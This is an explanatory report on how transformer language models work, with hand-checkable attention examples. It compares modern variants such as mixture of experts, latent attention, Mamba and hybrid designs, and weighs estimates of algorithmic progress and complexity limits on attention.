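# Whether the transformer will last, and how techniques found at frontier AI labs spread

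## What is a transformer, and what would count as replacing it?

A transformer is a neural network architecture, meaning a plan of which computations a network performs and how they connect. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017, and it now underlies GPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other leading language model. Engineers have since altered many of its parts, and researchers have proposed several rivals. People in the field disagree about whether the design will carry AI much further or be replaced. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a transformer works, partly because people use the word "transformer" for the network, the way it learns and the way it generates text.

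### Tokens, weights and training

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026). Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used about 37,000 tokens for English–German translation; some models of 2026 have more than 260,000. The network first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 model). At the end, it estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats this cycle as the basic way large models generate text.

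The steps between the first and the last are long chains of multiplication and addition. The learned numbers in those chains are the weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. They start as random values, and training adjusts them into useful ones. The correct answers used in training come from the text itself. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes how the output at position k learns to predict token k+1 from tokens 1 to k, so a passage of 1,000 tokens provides about a thousand training examples at once. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 20% gives 1.61.

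Calculus then yields the gradient, which shows for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the opposite way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Vaswani and colleagues used a refinement of this rule called Adam and trained their base model in 100,000 steps, which took 12 hours. Developers normally stop adjusting the weights before they release a model, so using it doesn't change them.

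### Inside a transformer block

The vectors pass through a stack of blocks that have the same layout but different weights. In each block, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately.

For attention, the network multiplies each token's vector by three separate weight matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at this position, the key represents the kind that the token can offer, and the value carries the information itself. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

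Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of query and key, namely their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results). Softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output for a token is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

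Take the tokens "the", "dog" and "barked", with d = 4 and with invented numbers small enough to check by hand.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| barked | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The dot products of the query of "barked" with the keys of "the", "dog" and "barked" are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing these by √4 = 2 gives 0, 2 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 7.389 and 2.718, which add up to 11.107, so the shares are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. The output for "barked" is 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 4) + 0.245 × (2, 0) = (0.58, 2.66). Most of it comes from "dog", as it should if the network is to represent who barked.

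The other two tokens attend to fewer tokens because a language model that writes from left to right applies a causal mask, which blocks every token from attending to later ones. Without the mask, the network could copy the answer during training. "The" can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value, (1, 0). "Dog" has scores of 1 and 0 after the division, which give shares of 0.731 and 0.269 and an output of (0.73, 1.08).

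The division by √d matters more in a real network. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with the paper's d of 64, scores are typically about 8 in size. Two scores that differ by 8 give shares that differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extremes make the gradient too small for the network to learn from, so they scaled the scores down. They also ran eight attention operations, or heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own weight matrices, because a single average blurs together different kinds of relations between words.

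The feed-forward layer applies the same formula to every token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. The paper's dimensions imply about 2.1 million weights in each feed-forward layer, compared with about 1 million in each attention layer. Both layers have a residual connection, which means the network adds the layer's output to its input and then rescales the sum. Each layer therefore corrects the vector instead of replacing it, which helps the gradient reach the early blocks of a deep stack. The attention formula does not depend on word order, so the network also needs a signal of position, which the 2017 model added to the vectors at the start.

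### The cost of comparing every token with every other

Three tokens needed 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 comparisons between a query and a key. A causal sequence of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2 comparisons in every head of every layer. Doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, from 500,500 to 2,001,000.

Recomputing everything for each new token would repeat most of that work, since the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache. When token 1,001 arrives, the network computes one new query, key and value, compares the query with 1,001 keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. This saves arithmetic but uses memory. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context, while the number of comparisons needed to read in a prompt grows with the square of the prompt's length (Tan, Shen and colleagues,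 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*).

Vaswani and colleagues accepted this drawback to gain speed. The best translation systems before theirs were mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which read one token after another and carry forward a memory of fixed size, called a recurrent state. A recurrent layer must take n steps in sequence for n tokens, however many processors are free, whereas attention can process all positions at once. On a standard English–German test the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 26.4 for the best earlier combination of several models, and it trained in three and a half days on eight processors. They also noted that attention takes fewer operations per layer than recurrence as long as the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. Single sentences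 met that condition in 2017, but the whole books and code bases that models now read do not, which explains much of the present interest in alternatives.

### Four choices that people run together

Besides the design of the network, developers of a language model can change the learning rule, when learning stops, and the order in which the model produces its output.

| Choice | Usual today | An alternative |
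|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer blocks | Layers that carry a recurrent state |
| Learning rule | Gradient descent on predicting the next token | Gradient descent on rewards for good answers |
| When learning stops | Before release | Weights that change while the model is in use |
| Order of output | One token at a time, left to right | A whole block at once, refined in several passes |

The distinction matters for one of the main complaints about transformers, that their weights stay frozen while they are in use. Weights freeze when developers decide to stop training them, and switching to a different network doesn't change that. Tan and colleagues point out that in Mamba, one of the best-known recurrent alternatives, the state changes with every token the model reads, but the weights that govern those changes stay fixed.

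Text diffusion models show the same thing for the order of output. Most of them use a transformer as their network, including the earlier Mercury models from the start-up Inception. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* (February 2026) nevertheless described the launch as part of the industry's search for what comes "after the Transformer".

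Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how the two fit together. In training, the network learned to recover the original text after some of its tokens had been replaced with random ones. To write, the model first reads the prompt with ordinary causal attention and fills a key-value cache. It then starts from a block of 256 random tokens and predicts all of them together, with attention running in both directions inside the block. It repeats this until the text settles, after about 12 passes on average, then adds the finished block to the cache and starts the next. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), this yields around 1,500 tokens per second on a single processor. The developers started from the weights of Gemma 4, a conventional transformer, and retrained them with less than a tenth of the tokens that Gemma 4 had needed. The resulting model can still write from left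 to right with only a small loss of quality.

O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, rate the model's output below that of standard Gemma 4, and they expect little gain on busy servers, which can already fill their processors by handling many users at once. The model is still a transformer. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists seven other projects that turned left-to-right models into diffusion models and largely kept the trained weights. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LLaDA, a transformer trained for diffusion from the start, which has no causal mask and hence no key-value cache. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, put left-to-right writing and diffusion in one mathematical framework, as different orders of filling in the same text.

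### Three degrees of change

People who bet on the transformer's future have defined its end in different ways. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a question on a prediction market site, tracks a bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. The term "Transformer-like" leaves much open to interpretation. Under the rules of another Manifold question, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, text diffusion would count as a new architecture, but mixture of experts, which splits a layer into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, would not. By the distinctions above, it is right to exclude mixture of experts, which changes the network a little, but wrong to include diffusion, which need not change it at all.

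A more useful test is whether the network can still look up individual earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues separate how much of the past can influence a model's memory from whether each past item remains separately retrievable. A key-value cache keeps every token retrievable. A recurrent state may bear traces of the whole text, but it has merged them, and the network can no longer pick out one token. Sorted this way, new designs fall into three degrees of change:

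- An improved transformer relies on attention throughout but makes it cheaper or better, for instance by storing fewer keys and values or by comparing each query with only some of the keys. Mixture of experts belongs here too.
- A hybrid has some attention layers and some layers that carry a recurrent state.
- A replacement has no attention layers and depends on something else, such as a recurrent state, for everything it retains of the text.

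The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Jamba, a hybrid, has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and one could fairly call it a Mamba model with some attention added. Tan and colleagues also use "hybrid" for models that mix full and restricted attention but have no recurrent state. By the test used here, those are improved transformers, so Tan and colleagues count more hybrids than this report would. Replacements exist as working models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalog of 102 designs, includes a 7-billion-weight xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM.

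### Two senses of "stepping stone"

People who call the transformer a stepping stone may mean that a better design will replace it, that AI built on transformers will help find that design, or both. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, combined the two ideas in March 2026, when he bet that another architecture remains to be found that would be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs" and suggested using present models to look for it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of the view that larger models are enough, took the remark as a retreat. The quotation alone can equally be read as confidence in what current models can do for research.

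An architecture can be a stepping stone in one sense but not the other. The LSTM was one only in the sense that something better superseded it. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the eight people who wrote the 2017 paper, proposed replacing recurrence with attention without help from any LSTM. Transformers could speed up AI research for years while every improvement they help to find is an improved transformer. OpenAI is putting people on the search for a better architecture. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, another of the eight, away from Google to lead its architecture research, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026).

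Both companies are frontier labs, which train models near the limit of current capability and have the computing power to do so. A technique spreads when it passes from the people who found it to others, whether through a published paper, as the transformer did, or in some other way.

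## How far have today's models moved from the 2017 design?

Engineers have changed almost every part of the transformer since 2017, yet most strong models with public designs can still look up individual earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues compared 11 high-performing open models in September 2026 and found that this ability persists even as attention designs grow more varied.

Marin 535B-A23B is a good model to examine because its builders at Open Athena, a team of about ten people, publish their plans, forecasts and measurements as they go. It has 535 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them to process each token. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Larry Dial (2026) dates the end of its pretraining, the long first phase of learning to predict text, to November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens.

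| Part | The 2017 base model | Marin 535B-A23B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each token's vector | 512 | 6,144 |
| Feed-forward layer | One, used by every token | 384 experts, of which each token uses 8, plus 2 that every token uses |
| Reach of attention | The whole text | The last 2,048 tokens in three layers out of four, the whole text in the fourth |
| Heads per layer | 8, each with its own keys and values | 48 for queries, which share 12 or 6 sets of keys and values |
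| Position | Added to the vectors at the start | Rotation of queries and keys in the local layers, no signal in the others |
| Optimizer | Adam | A variant of Muon |

Dial's team had 768 Nvidia GB200 processors from mid-July and a December deadline. They wanted a run that would not fail, a loss they could forecast, and a design close enough to the published literature that they could apply what others had learned. Two smaller mixture-of-experts models had already finished within 1% of their forecast loss, with no sudden jumps. That evidence would no longer have applied if the team had used a part very different from those in the two runs, so they needed to expect a clear gain elsewhere to justify one.

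### Mixture of experts

The largest change is in the feed-forward layer. In place of one such layer, Marin has 384 smaller ones, called experts. A learned router gives each expert a score for the token at hand, keeps the eight highest and mixes the outputs of those eight experts:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here x is the token's vector, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and g₁ to g₈ are their scores, which the network rescales to add up to 2.5. Two other experts process every token regardless of the router's choices.

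Adding experts therefore adds weights without adding arithmetic per token. Marin uses about 4% of its weights on each token. MiniMax-M2 also uses about 4%, or 9.8 billion of its 230 billion weights (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026). Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee, uses 13 billion of its 400 billion (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

Using experts requires more communication between processors. During training each weight takes up 16 bytes, because the software also stores its gradient and the optimizer's records. That comes to almost 8 TiB for Marin, while one of its processors has 185 GiB of memory. The team first planned for each processor to gather a layer's weights whenever it needed them, which limited the model to 360 billion weights. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes the method that made 535 billion weights practical, with 23 billion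 still active. Each expert stays on its own processor, and the token vectors travel to it and back. To halve the traffic, the network first compresses each vector from 6,144 numbers to 3,072. Each expert can take only a fixed number of tokens at a time, and the software drops any surplus. Wojdyla put the share of dropped assignments at 3.4%.

The team's best evidence for the recipe comes from an earlier model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts its speed-up over the group's recipe without experts at 6.7× in theory and 3.6× on the hardware the team used. The comparison is between two whole recipes, so the experts may not account for all of the speed-up.

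### Cheaper attention

In three of every four Marin layers, a token attends only to the latest 2,048 tokens. The fourth layer is global and covers the whole text. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one head makes about 5 billion comparisons in a global layer and about 0.2 billion in a local layer. Across all 48 layers, this mixture makes 28% of the comparisons that full attention would. Distant information can still reach every layer, because the global layers add it to the vectors that the local layers take as input.

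Marin's position signal differs between the two types of layer. In the local ones, half the numbers in each query and key form pairs, and the network treats each pair as an arrow and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose the query stands at position m, the key at position n, and the angle per position is θ. The dot product of the two arrows is then

|q||k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

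where φ is the angle between them before the rotation. Only the gap m − n enters the score, so two words five tokens apart interact in the same way at the start of a book and at its end. The global layers have no position signal at all and rely on the causal mask and on what the local layers have already written into the vectors.

Softmax makes a head's attention shares add up to one, so the head must return something even when no earlier token is relevant. Gated attention fixes this by multiplying the head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. The gate can reduce the output almost to nothing.

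Grouped queries save memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Each of Marin's 48 heads still forms its own queries. In the global layers, eight heads share a set, so each layer stores 6 sets. In the local layers, four heads share a set, so each layer stores 12.

The size of the key-value cache shows why designers bother. Take a model with 48 layers, 8 sets of keys and values in each, 128 numbers in every key and value, and 2 bytes per number. Each token then adds

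48 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 196,608 bytes

to the cache, where one factor of 2 stands for having both a key and a value and the other for the bytes. That is about 197 kB per token, or 20 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, and a company must hold that much for each user it serves at the same time. The same sum for other designs, all with 48 layers, gives the following.

| Design | Growth per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens |
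|---|---|---|
| All 48 heads keep their own keys and values | 1.18 MB | 118 GB |
| 8 shared sets in every layer | 197 kB | 20 GB |
| Latent attention with 512 numbers per layer | 49 kB | 4.9 GB |
| Marin's local and global layers | 37 kB | 4.1 GB |

Marin's figure includes about 0.45 GB for the local layers. That amount stops growing after 2,048 tokens because the software can discard anything older. The team trained the model on passages of up to about 65,000 tokens, so its entry in the last column is only for comparison.

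Multi-head latent attention, the design in the third row, doesn't store keys and values at all. For each token it stores one short vector c, the latent, from which two learned matrices could rebuild the keys and values of every head. In practice the network rarely has to rebuild them. If a key is k = cW, then the score of a query q is

q·kᵀ = q(cW)ᵀ = (qWᵀ)cᵀ

so the network can multiply the query by Wᵀ once and compare the result directly with all the stored latents. The same trick works for the values: the network averages the latents first and multiplies the average by the value matrix afterwards. The memory saving thus costs little extra arithmetic. According to the conference paper *Muon*, latent attention combined with mixture of experts and the Muon optimizer cut memory by 68% and made generation 3.2 times faster, though it gives those figures for the whole combination.

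### The optimizer

Muon changes the learning rule, not the network, but it belongs in an account of modern recipes because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, using the recent history of that weight's gradient. Muon works on a whole weight matrix. The gradient of that matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction. Usually a few directions are strong and many are weak. Muon discards Σ and steps along UVᵀ, so its steps are equally large in the weak and strong directions.

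Estimates of the gain differ. *Muon* reports that the optimizer reaches a target loss with 48–52% of the training compute of AdamW, a common refinement of Adam, which is about a twofold gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which carefully tuned both AdamW and its rivals, found a gain of at most 1.4× for Muon and its relatives on models below 0.5 billion weights, and only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. If the gain shrinks with size, much of the enthusiasm for Muon reflects weak baselines, but tests that end at 1.2 billion weights can't show whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

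Marin's variant also fixes the overall size of each weight matrix during training. Dial's team found that this harmed the table that turns tokens into vectors. In a small test model, it looked harmless at the planned learning rate, but the worst gradient spike was about 60 times the median at 1.2 times that rate and about 700 times the median at 1.4 times that rate. The team moved the table back to plain Adam. Several other choices on Dial's list likewise keep numbers from growing or shrinking out of range.

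### From attention to a fixed-size state

All the changes so far leave a model that looks up earlier tokens. Linear attention gives that up, and it follows from the ordinary formula in a few steps. Leave out the softmax, so that each value counts in proportion to its raw score. The output for token t becomes

o_t = (q_t·k₁)v₁ + (q_t·k₂)v₂ + … + (q_t·k_t)v_t

The query appears in every term, so one can take it outside the sum:

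o_t = q_t S_t, where S_t = k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + … + k_tᵀv_t

Each product kᵀv is a small matrix, and S_t is their sum. When a new token arrives, the network adds its product to the previous sum, S_t = S_{t−1} + k_tᵀv_t, and can then discard the key and the value. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, in which a matrix A_t first changes S_{t−1}: S_t = A_tS_{t−1} + k_tᵀv_t. Most recent designs differ mainly in their choice of A_t.

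The shortcut can come close to the original, as it does in the earlier example, "the dog barked". The products of its three keys and values add up to a matrix with the rows (0, 8), (1, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 4). Multiplying the query of "barked", (2, 0, 1, 0), by this matrix gives (4, 16). Dividing by the total of the three scores, 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, gives (0.67, 2.67), compared with (0.58, 2.66) with softmax. The matrix is the state, and it would still hold eight numbers after a million tokens.

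This method loses exact recall. Suppose a later token's query is the key of "dog", (2, 0, 0, 1). The result is (1, 20), or (0.2, 4) after dividing by the key's score with itself, which is 5, whereas the value stored for "dog" was (0, 4). The extra 0.2 comes from "the", whose key also has a 1 in the fourth place. Perpendicular keys don't interfere with each other, but keys of 128 numbers allow at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, and a long document has far more tokens than that. A state of 128 × 128 numbers takes up as much memory as the cached keys and values of 64 tokens. Softmax attention avoids most of this blurring because its cache holds every item separately and softmax magnifies the difference between the best match and the rest.

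Designers have found two ways to use the limited space better. The delta rule subtracts what the state already holds under a key before writing the new value:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_tᵀ(v_t − k_tS_{t−1})

where β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how thoroughly to overwrite, and the key has length one. If a program sets x to 5 and later to 7, plain addition under the key for x would return 12. The delta rule with β = 1 returns 7. A gate adds deliberate forgetting, by multiplying the old state by a factor below one that the network computes from the current token. The combination goes by the name Gated DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each entry of the key its own forgetting factor in place of one factor for the whole state. Under such an update everything in the state can only fade, faster in some directions than in others, as *Understanding Mamba-3 Through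 Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) derives by holding the update fixed and examining its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks each direction. They are all real and lie between 0 and 1.

Selective state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, reach a similar place from control theory. They start from an equation for a state that changes continuously in time and convert it into steps, one per token. For Mamba-2, with h as the state and x as the input, the steps are

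h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t,  y_t = C_tᵀh_t

with α_t = e^(Δ_t·A), where A is negative, and γ_t = Δ_t. "Selective" means that the network computes B, C and the step size Δ from the current token. A large Δ makes the state forget quickly and weights the new token heavily. With A = −1, a step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, and a step of 2 keeps 14%. If B plays the part of the key, C of the query and x of the value, and if nothing fades, this is linear attention again.

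Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, changed three things:

- The update draws on the previous input as well as the current one, which approximates the underlying equation more accurately.
- The state consists of complex numbers, so an update can rotate it as well as shrink it. Consider whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A state that starts at 1 and turns by 180 degrees at every one ends at −1 exactly when the count is odd. A factor between 0 and 1 can never flip the sign.
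- Each step updates the state with a larger matrix multiplication. This means up to four times as much arithmetic per token as in Mamba-2, in about the same time, because the processor would otherwise have sat idle while it waited for memory.

At 1.5 billion weights, Mamba-3 scored on average 2.2 points higher than a transformer and 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet across language benchmarks. It solved arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing on them. These are small models, and Lan and colleagues note that purely recurrent designs still generally trail transformers on long texts and on tasks that depend on recall.

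### Hybrids

A natural response is to have most layers carry a state and keep a few attention layers, which can retrieve information from earlier in the text. Many open models now do this, usually with attention in one of every four layers.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Recurrent layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
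| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| OLMo-Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet that can also flip signs | 3 |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Lightning Attention 2 | 4 |
| Ling-2.6-flash | Lightning Attention 2 | 7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | Mamba-2 | 9 |

The last five rows come from *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has 48 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 80 billion, and each uses about 3 billion per token. A ratio of three to one removes about three quarters of the cache, since only the attention layers still need one. On a processor with 48 GB of memory and inputs of 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5 completed 25 of 40 evaluations before running out of memory. The older Qwen3, which uses full attention throughout, completed one.

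They also tested recall by hiding facts in long texts and asking for them. The fairest comparison was between two versions of IBM's Granite 4.0 trained on the same data, one of them a hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 40 layers. In English, the hybrid scored 75% to the other version's 80% at 8,000 tokens, but 62% to 47% at 64,000. Across ten other languages, it did much worse at 8,000 tokens (52% to 71%) and nearly caught up at 64,000 (35% to 38%). The evaluations at 64,000 tokens took 13.5 hours for the hybrid and 61.5 for the other version. The hybrid does lose some recall, but the loss is uneven and smallest at the longer length, where it saves the most time.

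OLMo-Hybrid gives cleaner evidence on general quality, because its developers trained it on the same data as OLMo-3 so that the two could be compared. It performs slightly but consistently better than OLMo-3. Three out of four layers in OLMo-3 use local attention, so the result suggests that recurrent layers work better than local attention layers, but it isn't a direct test against full attention.

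Developers don't always need to train a hybrid from scratch. Lan and colleagues start from a finished transformer and train a linear-attention substitute for every layer to imitate the original. They then give each layer an adjustable weight that blends the two versions, and tune all the weights together on documents with hidden passkeys, with a small penalty for every layer that still relies on full attention. Layers whose weights still favor full attention after tuning keep it. The search takes 20 million tokens, compared with 20 billion and 50 billion for two earlier methods. The order of layers also matters. When Bandarkar and colleagues trained hybrids to imitate a full-attention model on multilingual text, all four layouts that began with an attention layer beat the customary one, which starts with recurrent layers, and the best learned up to 2.5 times faster.

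The Chinese company MiniMax went the other way. Its MiniMax-Text-01 of early 2025 was a hybrid, but M2, released that October, uses full attention in all 62 layers, with 48 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes the change to a preference for full attention at large scale. In a blog post at the time of the release, the company's engineers wrote that their hybrid had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning once they scaled it up, and that the software for serving such models was less mature. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a method in which each query consults only some of the stored tokens. This reduces the computation attention needs without merging the past into a state, so by the test used here MiniMax moved from a hybrid back to an improved transformer and has stayed there.

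### What is public about the closed models

Companies have disclosed much less about the models that most people use. Google described its 2025 Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers. OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style" model in 2023 and withheld its size and other details. In August 2025 it released the weights of two smaller gpt-oss models, which combine mixture of experts, grouped queries, rotary positions and alternating local and full attention. OpenAI has not said whether its flagship models share that design. Anthropic has published no comparable description, but its researchers have traced how information moves through the attention and feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so at least that model was a transformer.

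None of the three companies has disclosed how many weights its current flagship model has, what share of them it uses per token, what type of attention it uses, or whether it has recurrent layers. Outsiders can't infer these details from a long context window, because local attention, latent attention and recurrent layers all make long contexts practical. Tan and colleagues rightly mark such models as undisclosed in their inventory. Open models show what is possible and popular, but closed models may contain ideas that nobody outside the companies has seen.

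### What the improvements have been worth

Another measure of the distance from 2017 is how much less compute a modern recipe needs to train an equally good model. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the saving is surprisingly small, at under tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, and his estimate relies on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that cover progress up to mid-2023. He counts 2× for mixture of experts, perhaps 3× for the best versions. Five other refinements, including rotary positions and better tokenizers, together add less than 1.5×, and he allows another 2× for tricks that the experiments left out. The product is between 6 and 9.

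Other estimates are far higher. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or roughly a 1,400× gain in seven years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4× a year. Byrnes thinks Epoch's figure mostly reflects two changes whose value grew with scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a correction in 2022 to the balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. Suppose transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. Epoch's method would then record a tenfold gain even if nobody had improved the algorithm. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency lost in moving to a larger cluster and the company counts both the larger cluster and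 the restored efficiency as gains.

Byrnes also excludes better data and adjustments to particular hardware from his tenfold estimate. He leaves out methods that make long contexts practical, such as grouped queries and latent attention, because he doesn't know how to quantify them. His estimate therefore mostly doesn't cover the savings in the cache table above.

He checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He splits that 600-fold drop into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from hardware-specific tuning and 8× from better data. The split is plausible, but he chose the factors to fit the total, so it shows only that his view is consistent with the drop in cost.

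The best objection comes from Magic, a company that says it has gone well past his ceiling. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. Magic measured how well each model predicted text it had not trained on, and found a saving of 48× on private code and 45× on recent research papers. The savings against other open models varied more, down to 15× on mathematical reasoning against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Magic credits tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data.

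Byrnes counts data separately, so the two claims can both hold only if data accounts for most of the gain. DeepSeek's recipe already includes mixture of experts and many other refinements. If those are worth about 5×, his ceiling leaves room for another 2× from algorithms, and data would have to supply the remaining 24×, three times what he allows for data with nanochat. That looks like a stretch, though it is possible, since Magic weighted its training data toward software and AI research and accepted weaker results on subjects such as sport and local news.

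Other evidence suggests that his figure is too low for 2026. Marin's theoretical 6.7× came on top of a recipe that was already recent, and he allows 2–3× for mixture of experts. Magic reads Moonshot's published results as a 2.5× gain for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2, which came out about a year earlier. His rate would give 1.3× over that time. But Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of new optimizers shrank as models grew, and Magic found that many tricks that help tiny models do nothing for large ones. The total gain seems more likely to be somewhat above tenfold than below it, but the case for a thousandfold gain from algorithms alone remains weak. Training a 2018-style transformer on Magic's own data would show how much of Magic's saving came from the data.

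## What can a transformer not compute, or not compute cheaply?

Critics of the transformer often cite theorems. The essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* lists several and concludes that the architecture "has a ceiling, and the ceiling is proved". Some of these are not specific to transformers. Kalai and Vempala's theorem on hallucination, for example, covers any language model with well-calibrated probabilities, whatever its architecture. Two results do apply to the transformer. One sets a minimum time for computing attention, and the other limits how many sequential steps a network can carry out in a single pass. Both rest on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disproved one of those assumptions.

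### The time that attention takes

Full attention over n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, and Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) argued in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that no method is likely to produce the same outputs with far fewer. They proved that computing attention takes at least about n^(2−ε) steps, for any ε above zero, if a conjecture called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. The theorem assumes that the length of the queries and keys grows faster than log n, and it applies to algorithms that must work on every input. The bound still holds if the outputs only need to be right to within a fixed percentage.

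Duman Keles and colleagues start their proof from the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide, given two lists of n vectors made of zeros and ones, whether some vector in the first list has a dot product of zero with some vector in the second. Nobody has found a method much faster than trying all n² pairs. They first convert this into the problem of deciding whether any pair has a dot product of at least t. Then they use the first list as queries and the second, multiplied by a constant C, as keys, and set every value to 1. Without softmax's division, the output for a query a is the sum of e^(C·a·b) over all the vectors b in the second list.

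Suppose each list has 1,000 vectors and C is 13.8, so each extra unit of dot product multiplies a term by about a million. If every dot product is at most t − 1, an output, which sums 1,000 terms, can't exceed 1,000·e^(C(t−1)). If one pair reaches t, its term alone is about 1,000,000·e^(C(t−1)). The size of the outputs therefore shows whether any pair reaches t, so a fast algorithm for attention would also be a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors. A longer version of the argument covers ordinary softmax attention.

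SETH bears on the orthogonal vectors problem because that problem can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to satisfy a formula with v yes-or-no variables and many clauses, each of which needs at least one of its conditions to hold. The encoding splits the variables into two halves and turns each of the 2^(v/2) settings of a half into a vector, with a 1 for every clause that setting leaves unsatisfied and a 0 for the rest. Two vectors, one from each half, have a dot product of zero exactly when their settings together satisfy every clause. Each half gives n = 2^(v/2) vectors, so finding such a pair in clearly fewer than n² steps would solve the puzzle in clearly fewer than the 2^v steps of trying every setting. SETH holds that no algorithm can do this once clauses may contain enough conditions.

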